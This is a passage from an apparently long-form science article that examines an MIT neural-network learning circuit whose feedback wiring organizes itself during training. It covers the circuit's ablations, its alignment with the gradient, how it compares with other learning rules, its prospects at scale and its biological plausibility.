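V affects the forward stream only by guiding changes to W̄, so if W̄ is frozen, changing V cannot affect the network's answers. The drafts compared the benefit of V̄ with that of making "W, V plastic together", which should perform exactly like making W alone plastic. The published article adds W̄ to that combination, which makes the result consistent with the rules.

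In the main results, the Kolen-Pollack method, which has plastic W and W̄ and cross-connections fixed at the identity matrix, scored 48.16%. The version of SAM with plastic W and W̄ and random frozen cross-connections must have scored lower than about 46%, since adding V̄ helped more than adding W̄. Fixed identity wiring therefore works better than fixed random wiring, and learning the cross-connections can make up the difference. This is the most direct evidence that the circuit's plasticity replaces wiring a designer would otherwise have to supply.

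Other parts of the ablation study are harder to interpret. When only W is plastic, the error reaches the hidden layers through fixed random weights, much as it does in feedback alignment. Yet feedback alignment scored 47.85%, almost eight points more. The frozen version of SAM also passes the error through a second random table, V̄, but it isn't obvious why this would lower accuracy so much. The learning rates could also be a cause, since Liao and colleagues do not report retuning them after freezing connections, and rates chosen for the full circuit may suit the frozen versions poorly. They give the ablation accuracies only as rounded figures, so small differences between the conditions are weak evidence.

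### One error value for everyone

The freezing experiments leave open the possibility that the hidden units do not need individual errors, and that a single value measuring how well a whole layer did would be enough. Liao and colleagues tested this in their February 2026 manuscript. They replaced the list of activities in each feedback layer with one shared number, such as the list's mean or norm (its overall size), and left the rest of the circuit unchanged.

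They report that learning became substantially worse but give no accuracy figures, and the published article omits the test. It is also unclear from the description whether they used the mean, the norm or both. The two discard different information. Suppose three feedback units have activities of 0.24, −0.1 and 0.3. The mean is about 0.15 and the norm is about 0.40. If all three errors reverse sign, the mean becomes about −0.15 but the norm stays the same, so a circuit that receives only the norm has no information about whether activity should rise or fall.

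So it isn't surprising that this replacement hurt performance. The result shows that SAM, as designed, uses the differences between error signals, but it doesn't rule out every rule based on a shared value. Some reinforcement learning methods combine a single reward with small random variations in each unit's activity, so that every unit can estimate its own effect. These methods tend to learn slowly in large networks, but they would be a fairer comparison than a version of SAM with most of its signal removed.

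### A wider feedback stream

Liao and colleagues also tested wider feedback layers while keeping the forward layers at 200 units. They used CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, which they considered the hardest of the seven collections. Accuracy improved with width and peaked when the feedback stream was roughly five to eight times as large as the forward stream. They connect this with the brain, where feedback fibers outnumber forward ones in some places.

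In the text, "five to eight times" is a ratio of parameter counts (numbers of weights), but the corresponding plots in the 2024 preprint have the ratio of hidden-layer *sizes* on the horizontal axis. With layer sizes at the caption's peak ratio of 7.5, each feedback layer would have 1,500 units. The W̄ between two such layers would have 2.25 million weights, 56 times as many as the 40,000 in the matching W.

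The ratio of layer sizes is a safer way to state the finding than the ratio of total weights, which changes with image size. For CIFAR-10, the forward stream has about 700,000 weights, most of them in the connections from the input, and the widened feedback stream would have about 4.5 million, or 6.5 times as many. STL-10 has larger images, so its forward stream has about 5.6 million weights, more than the same feedback stream would have.

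The researchers also repeated the width experiment with six activation functions, including ReLU and a purely linear one. The preprint's caption places these functions in the feedback stream, but the captions of the later versions place them in the forward stream. The preprint is probably right, because a forward stream with no nonlinearity would be a linear model, which reaches only about 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the plot for these networks starts at 44%.

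Wider feedback layers may help because they can carry more independent combinations of errors, or because they make it easier for the feedback stream to match the forward one. They may also simply make the learning steps larger. The preconditioner H = V̄V̄ᵀ sums contributions from all the feedback units, so a wider layer can make H larger, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate. Unless the researchers rescaled the starting weights or retuned the learning rates at every width, this could explain part of the improvement. The main comparison is unaffected because its feedback layers had the standard width of 200 units.

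### How closely did training follow the gradient?

A network can become accurate without following the gradient, so Liao and colleagues compared SAM's changes to W with those that backpropagation would have made. For the *PNAS* article, they trained a network with three hidden layers on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data (about 9,800 steps) and made this comparison every five steps. The similarity increased during training and reached what they call a high level.

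They also measured the two kinds of alignment that the theory relies on. V and the transpose of V̄ became almost perfectly aligned in every layer, so the cross-connections had enough time to match in this network. The mismatch between the two routes from the forward stream to the feedback stream, V(lower)Wᵀ and W̄V(upper), shrank in most layers but not all.

In the February manuscript, the group reported that changes to V̄ faded toward zero, but in the new measurements, the learning signals for V and V̄ stayed at a steady, positive level. This fits the reworked proof, which requires V and V̄ to match but not to stop changing.

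The alignment measurements and the accuracy table come from different versions of the circuit. The benchmark runs used the group's 2024–2025 code, whose pseudocode leaves out the gate that stops silent units from learning. The alignment runs used the 2026 code, which includes the gate, and they also used equal learning rates for V and V̄ and stronger weight decay on both. Liao and colleagues say they saw no qualitative difference between the two forms of the rules. That may well be true, but they have shown high benchmark accuracy and close agreement with the gradient in different versions.

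The authors also published a run that failed. With a fourth hidden layer and otherwise identical settings, training began normally and then diverged. V and V̄ were still well aligned at that point, but the mismatch between the two routes rose in some layers at about the time the instability appeared. The authors chose this run as an illustration, and they write that adjusting the learning rates can often restore stability at this depth. They do not yet have a theory of when the mismatch grows or shrinks.

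## In what sense does the network build its own learning machinery?

Michalowski's article for MIT has a headline about networks that "build their own learning machinery". Whether that is accurate depends on which parts count as machinery. The table lists the parts of the standard CIFAR-10 network and what determines each one. This network has three hidden layers of 200 units in each stream.

| Part | Determined by | Details |
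|---|---|---|
| Forward weights, W | Training | About 696,000 weights |
| Return weights, W̄ | Training | About 82,000 weights |
| Cross-connections, V and V̄ | Training | 240,000 weights beside the hidden layers |
| Preconditioner, H | Training | Follows from V̄ |
| Layout | Researchers | Number and width of layers, two streams |
| Types of connection | Researchers | W and W̄ drive activity, V and V̄ only guide learning |
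| Targets and errors | Researchers | Labels, error function, one-to-one links at the error module |
| Timing | Researchers | Forward pass, then feedback pass, then weight changes |
| Rules | Researchers | Four learning rules, ReLU |
| Settings | Researchers | Learning rates and their ratios, weight decay |

Training therefore sets about 322,000 weights in addition to the forward ones, and these extra weights form the route that errors travel. In backpropagation, a program supplies that whole route, and in the Kolen-Pollack and mirror methods, the designer still supplies the cross-connections.

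The rules do not form during training. Liao and colleagues define a learning circuit as "the machinery that turns experience into inference weight changes", which includes the rules, because without them experience would not change any weights. The headline is therefore accurate about the wiring that delivers errors but not about the procedure that uses them. "Build" also overstates what happens to the wiring, since every possible connection between neighboring layers exists from the start and training only adjusts its strength.

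Some of the supplied parts matter more than their short descriptions suggest. The group calls its plasticity rule "uniform", but Huh points out that the model still depends on the sharp division between driving and modulatory connections. Someone has to assign each connection a type. The timing also comes from outside the network, because no local rule produces the pause between the forward and feedback passes.

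The numerical settings can decide whether the circuit forms. In the runs that measured alignment, Liao and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001 for W and W̄ and 0.01 for V and V̄, although the article's main text says that decay was always uniform. If their software applied decay and momentum in the usual way, a decay of 0.01 would shrink the gap between V and the transpose of V̄ to less than 1% of its original size over the 9,800 steps, while a decay of 0.001 would leave about 61%. Accuracy also varied widely in the group's search over learning rates, which suggests that the rules assemble a good circuit only within a range of settings that someone has to find.

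The wiring can partly reorganize after it forms. Ziyin and colleagues trained a circuit with two input channels, one for images and one for noise that stood in for sound, and then swapped the two. An early swap had no significant effect on performance, but later swaps did lasting damage. The researchers compare this with critical periods in brain development and with experiments in which surgeons redirected young ferrets' visual input to the hearing pathway. However, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2019) reports critical periods in networks trained by ordinary backpropagation too, so the effect does not depend on a self-assembled feedback route.

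### Self-organization as a standard for brain models

Liao and colleagues argue that biological plausibility is a matter of degree, and that researchers should judge a model of the brain by how much of its structure organizes itself. They do not claim that their own model is free of assumptions.

The researchers start from the premise that a learning mechanism is plausible only if biology could produce it, a property they call biological realizability. The brain has no outside designer, so any mechanism it contains must ultimately have organized itself. The researchers therefore rank models by how much of the system organizes itself. At the lowest level, only the forward weights do. At the next, the circuit that adjusts those weights does too. Higher levels add the scaffold that hosts the circuit, such as its division into two streams, and then the developmental program that lays down the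 scaffold.

Backpropagation and feedback alignment are on the first rung, and the MIT circuit is on the second. Interesting structure inside a trained network does not move it to a higher rung. Researchers have found reusable patterns of activity and specialized inhibitory circuits in trained networks, but these arose while a designed learning rule adjusted the weights.

This standard reveals circularity in a model's architecture that the usual checklist of implausible operations misses. A model can avoid every operation on the list because its designer wired the feedback pathway by hand.

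Liao does not treat self-organization as sufficient. He told the McGovern Institute that it is "the first high-level framework", and that researchers can turn to the next criterion once they are comfortable using it as a measure. Further criteria are needed because a network with a simple Hebbian rule also organizes itself from random connections, but its weights grow without limit or fade to zero. Requiring good accuracy would exclude that network, but many self-organizing circuits might be equally accurate, and the ladder would not show which of them the brain uses.

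The ladder also compares models by the level they explain without weighing their assumptions. In burst-based models, the same neurons carry activity upward and errors downward, using rapid bursts of impulses for the errors, so the models need no second stream and no matching between streams. But Liao and colleagues object that no one has firmly established that bursts carry errors, and that the models assume a microcircuit that can already learn. The MIT circuit assembles more of its own wiring but needs an additional population of neurons, connections that never drive activity, and a pause between passes. It ranks higher on the ladder, but it is hard to say whether it assumes less overall.

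Brain regions may also differ in how much they rely on self-organization. Liao and colleagues think feedback alignment could suit the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, which have one-to-one partners, better than it suits the cortex. If so, a model on a lower rung would be more realistic for the cerebellum.

### Is evolution a designer?

Evolution has shaped brains for hundreds of millions of years, so a circuit could have arisen without a designer and still be largely in place before an animal learns anything. Liao and colleagues reply that "evolution did it" is not an explanation, because it would fit any circuit, or none, equally well. An explanation has to describe a process that would produce the observed structure.

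They are right about the bare appeal to evolution, but experiments could refute a detailed account of how genes guide a feedback fiber to its target. The absence of an outside designer does not by itself favor learning over such an account.

The same standard applies to the group's own scaffold. Liao and colleagues say the two streams are simple enough for development to supply. They also argue that stable perception nearly requires them, since strong driving connections between the streams would form closed loops that could amplify activity without limit. This is a good reason to expect circuits without the separation to fail, but it does not explain how a growing brain would produce the separation.

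### How much can a genome specify?

In *Could a computer scientist build a brain?*, Kerstjens and Zador treat brain development as a programming problem. A single cell must run a program that turns it into a brain. The program has to fit into about one gigabyte, roughly the size of a genome, and finish within about a year. It has to work at every scale, from the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* to the roughly 10 billion they give for a human brain.

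Storing the wiring directly works only for the smallest brains. A table with a yes or no for every ordered pair of the worm's neurons needs 302 × 302 = 91,204 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. For a fly with 100,000 neurons, the table takes 1.25 gigabytes, which is already over the limit. A list of only the existing connections would be shorter, because most pairs of neurons do not connect. But for 10 billion neurons with only 1,000 connections each, the list would still take more than 40,000 gigabytes, at 34 bits for each target's address.

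The MIT network is far below this limit. Its 322,000 learned feedback and cross-connection weights take up about 1.3 megabytes at 32 bits each, so a genome-sized program could store the finished circuit directly. The case for self-assembly therefore depends on what happens as circuits get larger.

A small genome does not rule out precise wiring, even in a large brain, because regular patterns have short descriptions. The instruction "connect each forward neuron to the feedback neuron beside it" is just as short for 200 million pairs as for 200. The difficulty is finding a developmental process that can carry it out.

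In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) tested how much useful wiring can pass through such a "genomic bottleneck". They trained a small network to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network acted as a compressed genome, taking the labels of two neurons and producing the strength of the connection between them. This compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, and the regenerated networks sometimes performed nearly as well as fully trained ones before learning from any examples. A genome too small to list every synapse can therefore encode a working circuit if the circuit has enough regularity. It is an open question whether the wiring for credit assignment is this regular.

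In their essay, Kerstjens and Zador also argue that axons searching blindly for their targets would take too long. The MIT network avoids the search by starting with every unit connected to every unit in the neighboring layers. That is practical for layers of 200 units, but two layers of a million units would need a trillion connections. A brain-sized version would need some earlier process to determine which neurons can reach each other, and the learning rules could then work on those connections.

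Some brain circuits start out with more connections than they keep. ScienceAlert's *Is The Brain Born 'Blank' or 'Full'?* describes an Institute of Science and Technology Austria study of a memory circuit in the mouse hippocampus. In the youngest mice, the connections were dense and seemingly random, and they became sparser and more organized with age. Peter Jonas, a neuroscientist on the team, calls this a pruning model. The researchers suggest that a dense start lets neurons connect efficiently, since distant cells do not first have to find each other. This makes a random starting point more believable, but the youngest mice were already 7 or 8 days old, and the team studied connections within one population of neurons, not between a forward and a feedback stream.

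### Self-organization before learning

Much of the structure that a learning model assumes may have organized itself earlier, during development. The Transmitter's *When is self-organization a mechanism in brain development?* (2026) gives the example of retinal waves, which are bursts of spontaneous activity that spread across the retina before an animal can see. Neighboring cells fire at about the same time, so the neurons they connect to receive information about which cells are neighbors. This process builds structure without images, labels or error signals.

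Cells in a growing brain may also get information about their position from their ancestry. SciTechDaily's *How Does a Single Cell Build a Brain?* (2026) describes a theory by Kerstjens, Zador and collaborators that cells rely partly on lineage because chemical signals weaken over distance. Lineage can indicate position because cells descended from the same progenitor tend to stay close together. In this theory, development produces a reliable layout without a "central organizer".

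Competition can even produce exclusive connections, which the MIT group treats as the least plausible assumption in earlier models. Liao and colleagues themselves cite the connections between motor neurons and muscles, where early development produces surplus synapses and activity then helps prune them. If a similar process paired the neurons in two cortical streams, a model that starts with one-to-one connections would begin after that process had finished. The pairing would still need an explanation, but it could come from development instead of learning.

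Ila Fiete's comparison of the genome to a box of cake mix suggests what a model should be allowed to assume. Fiete, who directs an MIT center that helped fund the *PNAS* study, makes the comparison in The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026). Genes specify the ingredients and a short list of directions, including "which things to combine, in what quantity and when". They do not specify the wiring between each pair of neurons, which emerges as simpler processes unfold.

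Most of what the MIT researchers supplied would fit into such a recipe, including the two populations of neurons, the two types of synapse and the ratios of the learning rates. The labels would not, because correct answers have to come from the world or from other parts of the brain. Liao and colleagues suggest that frontal areas of the cortex might compute the error, but their model does not include a circuit for this. The one-to-one connections at the error module are also hard to justify. The CIFAR-10 network has only ten output units, but a brain that represented its answers with many thousands of neurons would face the matching problem again at the top of the circuit.

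### A circuit without two streams

In the companion work, Ziyin and colleagues also tried to do without the scaffold. They used a simple evolutionary process to add and remove connections in a pool of neurons with no separate streams. The smallest version has four neurons and learns a linear regression task, in which the correct output is a weighted sum of the inputs.

Each neuron can fire at most twice. After the output neuron produces an answer, an error neuron fires with a strength equal to the difference between the answer and the target, and this signal can spread back through the pool. A synapse then changes in proportion to the product of a first and a last activity. If the receiving neuron fired twice, its two activities can come from different signals, and the rule is heterosynaptic. If it fired only once, the two activities are the same, and the rule becomes Hebbian. The circuit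 trains for 100 steps, and a smaller remaining error gives it a higher fitness. The process repeats for 200 generations.

On average across 400 runs that began with few connections, the share of neurons using the heterosynaptic rule rose from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the weight changes aligned increasingly well with the gradient. The researchers also evolved pools of 100 neurons. When these pools started with many connections, evolution thinned out the connections, and alignment with the gradient appeared suddenly as the pools became sparser.

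Liao and colleagues take this as evidence that their approach can extend beyond two fixed streams, and write that the only structure fixed in advance is the place where the error enters. But the researchers also set the limit of two firings, the learning rule, a preferred density of connections and the measure of fitness. The selection process uses task performance directly, unlike the learning rules in the main study. The task, linear regression, is also so easy that a network with no hidden units can solve it, so success does not show that evolution found a way to send errors through many layers.

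### Learning the rule itself

Other researchers have given networks more control over learning in ways quite different from the MIT approach. In meta-learning, the update rule is itself trained. An inner loop trains a network with a candidate rule, and an outer loop measures the result and adjusts the rule.

*Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning* (Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues, 2018) used an outer loop to find a learning rule that works without labels and uses only information available at each neuron. The outer loop favored rules whose features let a simple classifier learn from few labeled examples. The resulting rule worked in networks with widths and depths it had not been tuned for, and a rule developed on images transferred to a text task. Brian Cheung co-authored both this paper and the later MIT study.

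*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The system developed its learning rule from the experience of many agents in many environments. The rule outperformed all existing rules on a standard set of Atari video games, and beat several leading methods on difficult benchmarks that were not used to discover it.

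These systems learn the part of the machinery that the MIT researchers wrote by hand. But they need an outer loop that evaluates whole training runs, and Metz and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent in that loop. The MIT circuit trains without an outer loop, although the researchers' search over learning rates did a small part of what such a loop does.

### Growing the layers

*Neural networks grown and self-organized by noise* (Raghavan and Thomson, 2019) describes a single cell that divides until it has produced a layered network. Waves of spontaneous activity then spread across the first layer, much like retinal waves, and the second layer learns from them through a local rule. Because neighboring units in the first layer fire together, each unit in the second layer comes to collect signals from one small patch of the first. This produces a pooling layer, a standard component of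 image-recognition networks that engineers normally design.

The grown networks recognized handwritten digits as well as hand-designed networks did. The process worked for first layers of various shapes and tolerated some faulty units.

In this model, the scaffold organizes itself, but no circuit forms to send errors through the layers. This is roughly the reverse of the MIT result. It also doesn't fit well with the idea of a single ladder of levels, because a model can reach a deeper level while skipping the one above it. The two approaches might be combined, with spontaneous activity arranging the layers before error signals shape the connections between streams, though the growth process would first have to produce two streams instead of one.

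### Giving each neuron its own goal

Researchers in Göttingen have instead changed the objective each neuron optimizes. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2025) introduced "infomorphic" neurons in *A general framework for interpretable neural learning based on local information-theoretic goal functions*, also published in *PNAS*. Like the forward neurons in the MIT circuit, each infomorphic neuron receives two classes of input. One carries the data to be processed, and the other provides context, such as a label.

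The researchers divide the information in a neuron's output into parts. Some may be available only from the data, some only from the context, some from either input, and some only from the two together. A neuron's goal is a formula that assigns a value to each part, and the neuron's weights change to increase the total.

For supervised learning, the useful goal is for an output neuron to preserve the information that its two inputs share. If the neuron receives an image of a digit and the digit's label, it learns to respond to features of the image that predict the label, and it can then classify new images without the label. With other goals, the same kind of neuron stored memories or learned without labels.

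The goals make each neuron's role easier to interpret, since the formula describes what the neuron should preserve. They also let the network learn without computing a gradient for the whole network. But the researchers choose the goal and the sources of context, and a network of infomorphic neurons organizes what its units represent within those choices. The MIT circuit instead organizes the route that carries the signals for changing its units.

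## Could rules of this kind train large AI systems?

The MIT researchers promise little about training large AI systems. According to the McGovern Institute, Liao thinks a better understanding of the brain could ultimately help engineers develop networks that perform better or behave in more human-like ways. Liao and colleagues tested the circuit only on small image networks, using seven image collections with no more than 14 categories each and images no larger than 96 by 96 pixels. The record of the methods the circuit builds on is therefore the best guide to how it might perform at larger scale.

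### The ImageNet test

ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, helped convince researchers that deep networks trained by backpropagation were worth pursuing. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) used it to test feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. In target propagation, the feedback connections are trained to invert the forward layers, and they carry a desired activity for each layer instead of an error.

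Some of these methods had come close to backpropagation on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the versions of target propagation got 98.3% to 99.4% of the test images wrong, and feedback alignment got 93.1% wrong. Guessing would get 99.9% wrong. Backpropagation got 71.4% wrong on the same network, which is also poor, partly because the researchers had avoided convolution. Convolution requires neurons at different positions to share identical weights, and no known mechanism in the brain could make them do so. Without sharing, each position needs its own weights, so the researchers had to shrink the network to fit it into memory.

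Bartunov and colleagues warned that better tuning might make the methods work. They also argued that machine-learning benchmarks matter to neuroscience because people learn difficult tasks that have little to do with their evolutionary past. The brain therefore seems to have a powerful general-purpose way of learning, and a theory of it should handle difficult tasks too. However, a failure on ImageNet is weaker evidence than a success, because a network on its own lacks many other things that help a brain learn.

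Later in 2018, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets*, whose authors include Liao and Poggio, reported much better results with ordinary convolutional networks. One of the networks was ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and shortcuts that carry activity past some of them. Sign symmetry, which copies only the signs of the forward weights, gave it an error rate of 37.9%, compared with 33.1% for backpropagation. On AlexNet, an older design without shortcuts, sign symmetry did slightly better than backpropagation, at 47.6% against 49.2%. Sign symmetry also trained a network to locate objects in photographs, though it trailed backpropagation by a little more on that task.

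Akrout and colleagues closed most of the remaining gap in 2019 by letting the return weights learn. The table gives the percentage of ImageNet photographs each method got wrong. The first column comes from Bartunov's team, the second from the sign-symmetry study, and the last two from Akrout's team.

| Method | Network without weight sharing | ResNet-18 (2018) | ResNet-18 (2019) | ResNet-50 (2019) |
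|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 71.4 | 33.1 | 30.1 | 22.9 |
| Kolen-Pollack | – | – | 29.2 | 23.9 |
| Weight mirroring | – | – | 30.2 | 23.4 |
| Sign symmetry | – | 37.9 | 39.2 | 33.8 |
| Feedback alignment | 93.1 | 90.5 | 97.4 | 98.9 |

The MIT group's own benchmarks reveal little about whether a method will scale. The group found feedback alignment and the Kolen-Pollack method only 0.3 points apart on CIFAR-10, but they are 75 points apart on ImageNet with ResNet-50, where one of them fails almost completely.

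Even the successful methods had trouble when the network changed. *Two Routes to Scalable Credit Assignment without Weight Symmetry* confirmed that the Kolen-Pollack method matched backpropagation on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. But the method fell behind when the researchers used the settings chosen for ResNet-18 on a different 50-layer design and on networks of 101 and 152 layers. The right settings depended heavily on the architecture, which could be a problem for the MIT circuit because it has four learning rates to set.

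### From Kolen-Pollack to the MIT circuit

The Kolen-Pollack method is a special case of the MIT circuit, so its result is encouraging: at least one arrangement of the circuit can train a 50-layer network on ImageNet. This does not establish whether the circuit would reach a similarly good arrangement if it started from random cross-connections and used a linear feedback pass.

Depth is the most obvious obstacle. The proof in the *PNAS* article includes a rough upper limit on how much routing errors can grow as they pass down through the layers. If each layer can multiply an error by at most M, the limit grows as M raised to the number of layers. With M at 1.2, errors could grow about 22-fold over 17 layers and more than 7,000-fold over 49. Real errors may stay far below this worst case, but the published run with four hidden layers diverged under settings that worked for three. Huh considers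 it essential to find local mechanisms that limit these errors in deeper circuits.

Shortcuts of the kind used in ResNets, which help backpropagation in deep networks, pose a separate problem for the MIT circuit. In the forward pass, a shortcut adds a lower layer's activity directly to a higher layer, and backpropagation sends the error back along the same shortcut unchanged. In the MIT circuit, a feedback unit carries the error in a form that depends on V, which can differ between layers. Suppose V is 0.5 at the higher layer and 0.8 at the lower one, and the error is 0.3. The higher feedback unit carries 0.15 and the lower one should carry 0.24, but a fixed shortcut would deliver 0.15. The circuit would need either similar cross-connections at both layers or a plastic shortcut that learns to convert one form into the other.

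The ImageNet networks also relied on batch normalization. Akrout and colleagues acknowledge that a more brain-like version would have to replace both batch normalization and convolution. Liao and colleagues used no normalization in the runs that measured alignment. Adding batch normalization might stabilize a deeper version of their circuit, but it uses statistics from a whole batch of images, so no single synapse could carry it out.

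### Language models without full backpropagation

The largest recent success of local learning uses "local" in a much looser sense. In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models with 340 million to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. The researchers split each 24-layer model into two or four modules and let no gradient pass between them. Each module has a small network, called a head, attached to its end, which tries to predict the next token. The module learns from the head's errors, and the researchers discard the head after training.

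At 2 billion parameters, the version with two modules averaged 45.8% on six tests of language understanding and common sense, and the version with four averaged 45.3%. Backpropagation averaged 46.1%. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and a perplexity of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity was 20.9 with backpropagation, 21.6 with two modules and 22.2 with four. The relative gap shrank as the models grew.

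This is strong evidence that a language model can learn well without one gradient running through all its layers. It is much weaker evidence about synapse-level rules, because each module still has 6 or 12 layers that learn by ordinary backpropagation, which uses exact transposed weights. Dividing the model into more modules also takes more computation. Yin and colleagues calculated that eight modules would need 89% more per token in the smallest model, so they did not try them.

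The main improvement by Yin and colleagues even depends on copying weights. In earlier local methods, each head learned its own readout, the table that turns a module's activity into scores for every token in the vocabulary. Yin and colleagues gave every head a copy of the final module's readout and refreshed it during training. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, that table can hold 67 million weights. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and two modules, sharing the table raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 45.4%. There is no known way for a brain to distribute such copies, though it is easy on a computer.

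Sharing the readout made little difference in image classification, where even a random readout reduced accuracy only slightly. Language models have far more possible outputs, so a module needs better information about where each token sits in the readout. Here too, a test with a few categories did not reveal a weakness that appeared on a larger task.

Two other approaches don't use gradients. One, called evolution strategies, makes many copies of a network, changes each copy's weights slightly at random and scores the results. It then moves the original network's weights toward the changes that scored well. It updates every weight using the same scores, so it needs no feedback pathway and no separate error for each unit. However, it needs many trials to separate the effect of one weight from those of the others.

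*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reduces the computing resources the trials need by building each random change from two thin tables. Changing every weight in a 1,000 by 1,000 table normally takes a million random numbers, but multiplying a column of 1,000 by a row of 1,000 takes only 2,000. Each such change has rank one, but the average over many copies can have full rank. The researchers used the method to train a language model from scratch with weights stored as 8-bit integers, and increased the number of copies from 2 to 1,048,576. Their model was a recurrent network, which reads text one step at a time, rather than a transformer.

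*Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) applies a Monte Carlo method, which learns from random trials, to a small transformer that predicts text one character at a time. After 48 hours of training, the model correctly predicted 47% of the characters in unseen text, with a perplexity of 5.86. It could complete "nev" as "never", but its longer passages made little sense. Its perplexity looks far better than that of the billion-parameter models only because they predict tokens, and there are far more possible tokens than characters.

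None of these systems resembles the MIT circuit closely enough to show that the circuit could train a language model. Transformers also pose a new problem, because their attention layers combine information from different positions in a text in proportions that the network computes afresh for each text. Suppose an output takes 90% of its value from word A and 10% from word B in one sentence, and 20% and 80% in another. In each sentence, the output error should be sent back to the two words in those same proportions. Return weights that learn slowly from both sentences would settle near the averages, 0.55 and 0.45, which are wrong for both. A designer could pass the current proportions to the feedback stream, but this would bring back the exact matching between streams that the circuit was meant to avoid. ReLU already causes a mild form of this problem in the MIT circuit.

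### What the circuit costs to run

Backpropagation is more efficient on an ordinary computer. Between two layers of 200 units, it needs one table of 200 × 200 = 40,000 weights, while the MIT circuit needs four such tables, or 160,000 weights.

The arithmetic grows less than the storage. For each image, backpropagation uses the table once to send activity forward and once to send errors back, then calculates a change for every weight. In total, this takes about 120,000 multiplications. The MIT circuit calculates four sums and four sets of changes, which takes about 320,000 multiplications. These counts leave out weight decay and the optimizer's calculations.

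Widening the feedback stream requires many more weights. With 1,000 feedback units beside each layer of 200, the four tables hold 1.44 million weights, 36 times what backpropagation needs. The extra weights are needed only during learning, so after training an engineer could delete everything except W and run the network with the usual amount of memory and computation.

Full cross-connections would take too much memory in a large image network. The first layer of the ImageNet network used by Bartunov and colleagues has 48 units at each of 56 × 56 positions, or 150,528 units. With a feedback layer of the same size, V alone would have about 22.7 billion weights and take up 91 gigabytes at 32 bits each. The layer's forward connections have only about 37 million weights, because each unit receives input from a small patch of the image. Bartunov's team had a milder version of this problem with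 direct feedback alignment, which connects the output to every hidden unit. It used up the 16 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

Restricting each cross-connection to units at the same image position would reduce V to about 7.2 million weights. But the designer would then have to supply a map of which positions in the two streams correspond, adding to the structure that the circuit does not assemble itself.

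An ordinary computer gains nothing from avoiding weight transport. It keeps W in memory and can read the same numbers by row in the forward pass and by column in the backward pass, so it has no second copy to maintain. A separate W̄ adds storage and arithmetic only to approximate numbers the computer already has exactly.

The problems that backpropagation does cause engineers come from waiting. Each layer has to keep its activities in memory until the error has passed through every layer above it. Yin and colleagues removed much of this delay. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using four modules reduced peak memory per processor from 48.9 to 20.9 gigabytes. When the researchers spread a model across several processors in a pipeline, the freed memory allowed larger batches and up to 1.44 times the best speed they measured for backpropagation. The MIT circuit would not bring this benefit,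 because its errors also start at the top and descend layer by layer, and its rule for W requires the forward activity from before the errors arrived.

### Hardware that cannot easily move weights

Local rules make more sense on a chip whose weights are physical parts. In one common analog design, a grid of wires has an adjustable resistor at every crossing, and each resistor's conductance stores a weight. Voltages on the rows represent the activities of the input units. The current through each resistor is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents on each column add up to the next unit's total input. The grid does all these multiplications and additions in a single step, without moving any weights.

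Some of these grids can also run in reverse. Applying voltages to the columns and reading currents from the rows multiplies by the transposed weights, as backpropagation requires. Light can travel backward through some optical networks too. Weight transport may not be a serious problem on such hardware either. It is a problem when one-way parts such as amplifiers or light detectors sit between the weights, or when a neuromorphic chip stores each synapse's weight beside the receiving neuron and would have to send it elsewhere for the backward pass.

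Local rules may also cope better with manufacturing differences between devices. Suppose a control program records a weight as 0.4, but the device behaves as if it were 0.3. Backpropagation using the recorded weight would send back errors that are a third too large. A return weight that learned from the signals passing through the chip could adjust to 0.3 without anyone measuring the device. The MIT circuit might also tolerate some faulty units in its feedback layer, since no feedback unit has to be matched to a particular forward unit.

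The same imperfections could interfere with the circuit's own learning. V and V̄ align reliably only if they learn at matching rates, and physical devices vary in how strongly they respond to the same signal. Weight decay also requires very small changes. A device that divides the range from −1 to 1 into 256 steps has a step size of about 0.008. At a decay of 0.1% per update, a weight of 0.5 should shrink by 0.0005, about a sixteenth of a step. If the device rounds to the nearest value, the weight never decays, and nothing brings V and V̄ together. One remedy is to lower the weight by a full step at random, about once every 16 updates, which gives the right decay on average but adds noise.

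Liao and colleagues ran all their experiments on NVIDIA graphics processors, mostly the A100, where none of these faults arises and weight transport requires no extra hardware. The circuit needs at least four grids wherever backpropagation on a reversible grid needs one, so a test on analog hardware would have to count the additional devices for W̄, V and V̄ when comparing energy and chip area.

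## Does the brain have the signals and connections this circuit needs?

Liao and colleagues designed SAM to explain learning in the cortex, so evidence from real brains matters more than its performance on a chip. Experiments on mice now support one of its main requirements, that error signals differ from neuron to neuron. There is much less evidence for the plastic cross-connections that distinguish SAM from competing models.

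### Mice that steered a picture with a few neurons

The closest experiment comes from the laboratory of Mark Harnett, one of SAM's authors. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for teaching signals tailored to individual neurons. *Nature* published the study in February 2026, but the numbers below come from an earlier preprint.

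To recognize such a signal, an experimenter has to know which way each neuron should change. Valerio Francioni told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that recordings from someone learning the piano would show brain activity changing with skill, but not which neurons to adjust to make a better pianist. The researchers therefore created a task in which they decided what each neuron contributed.

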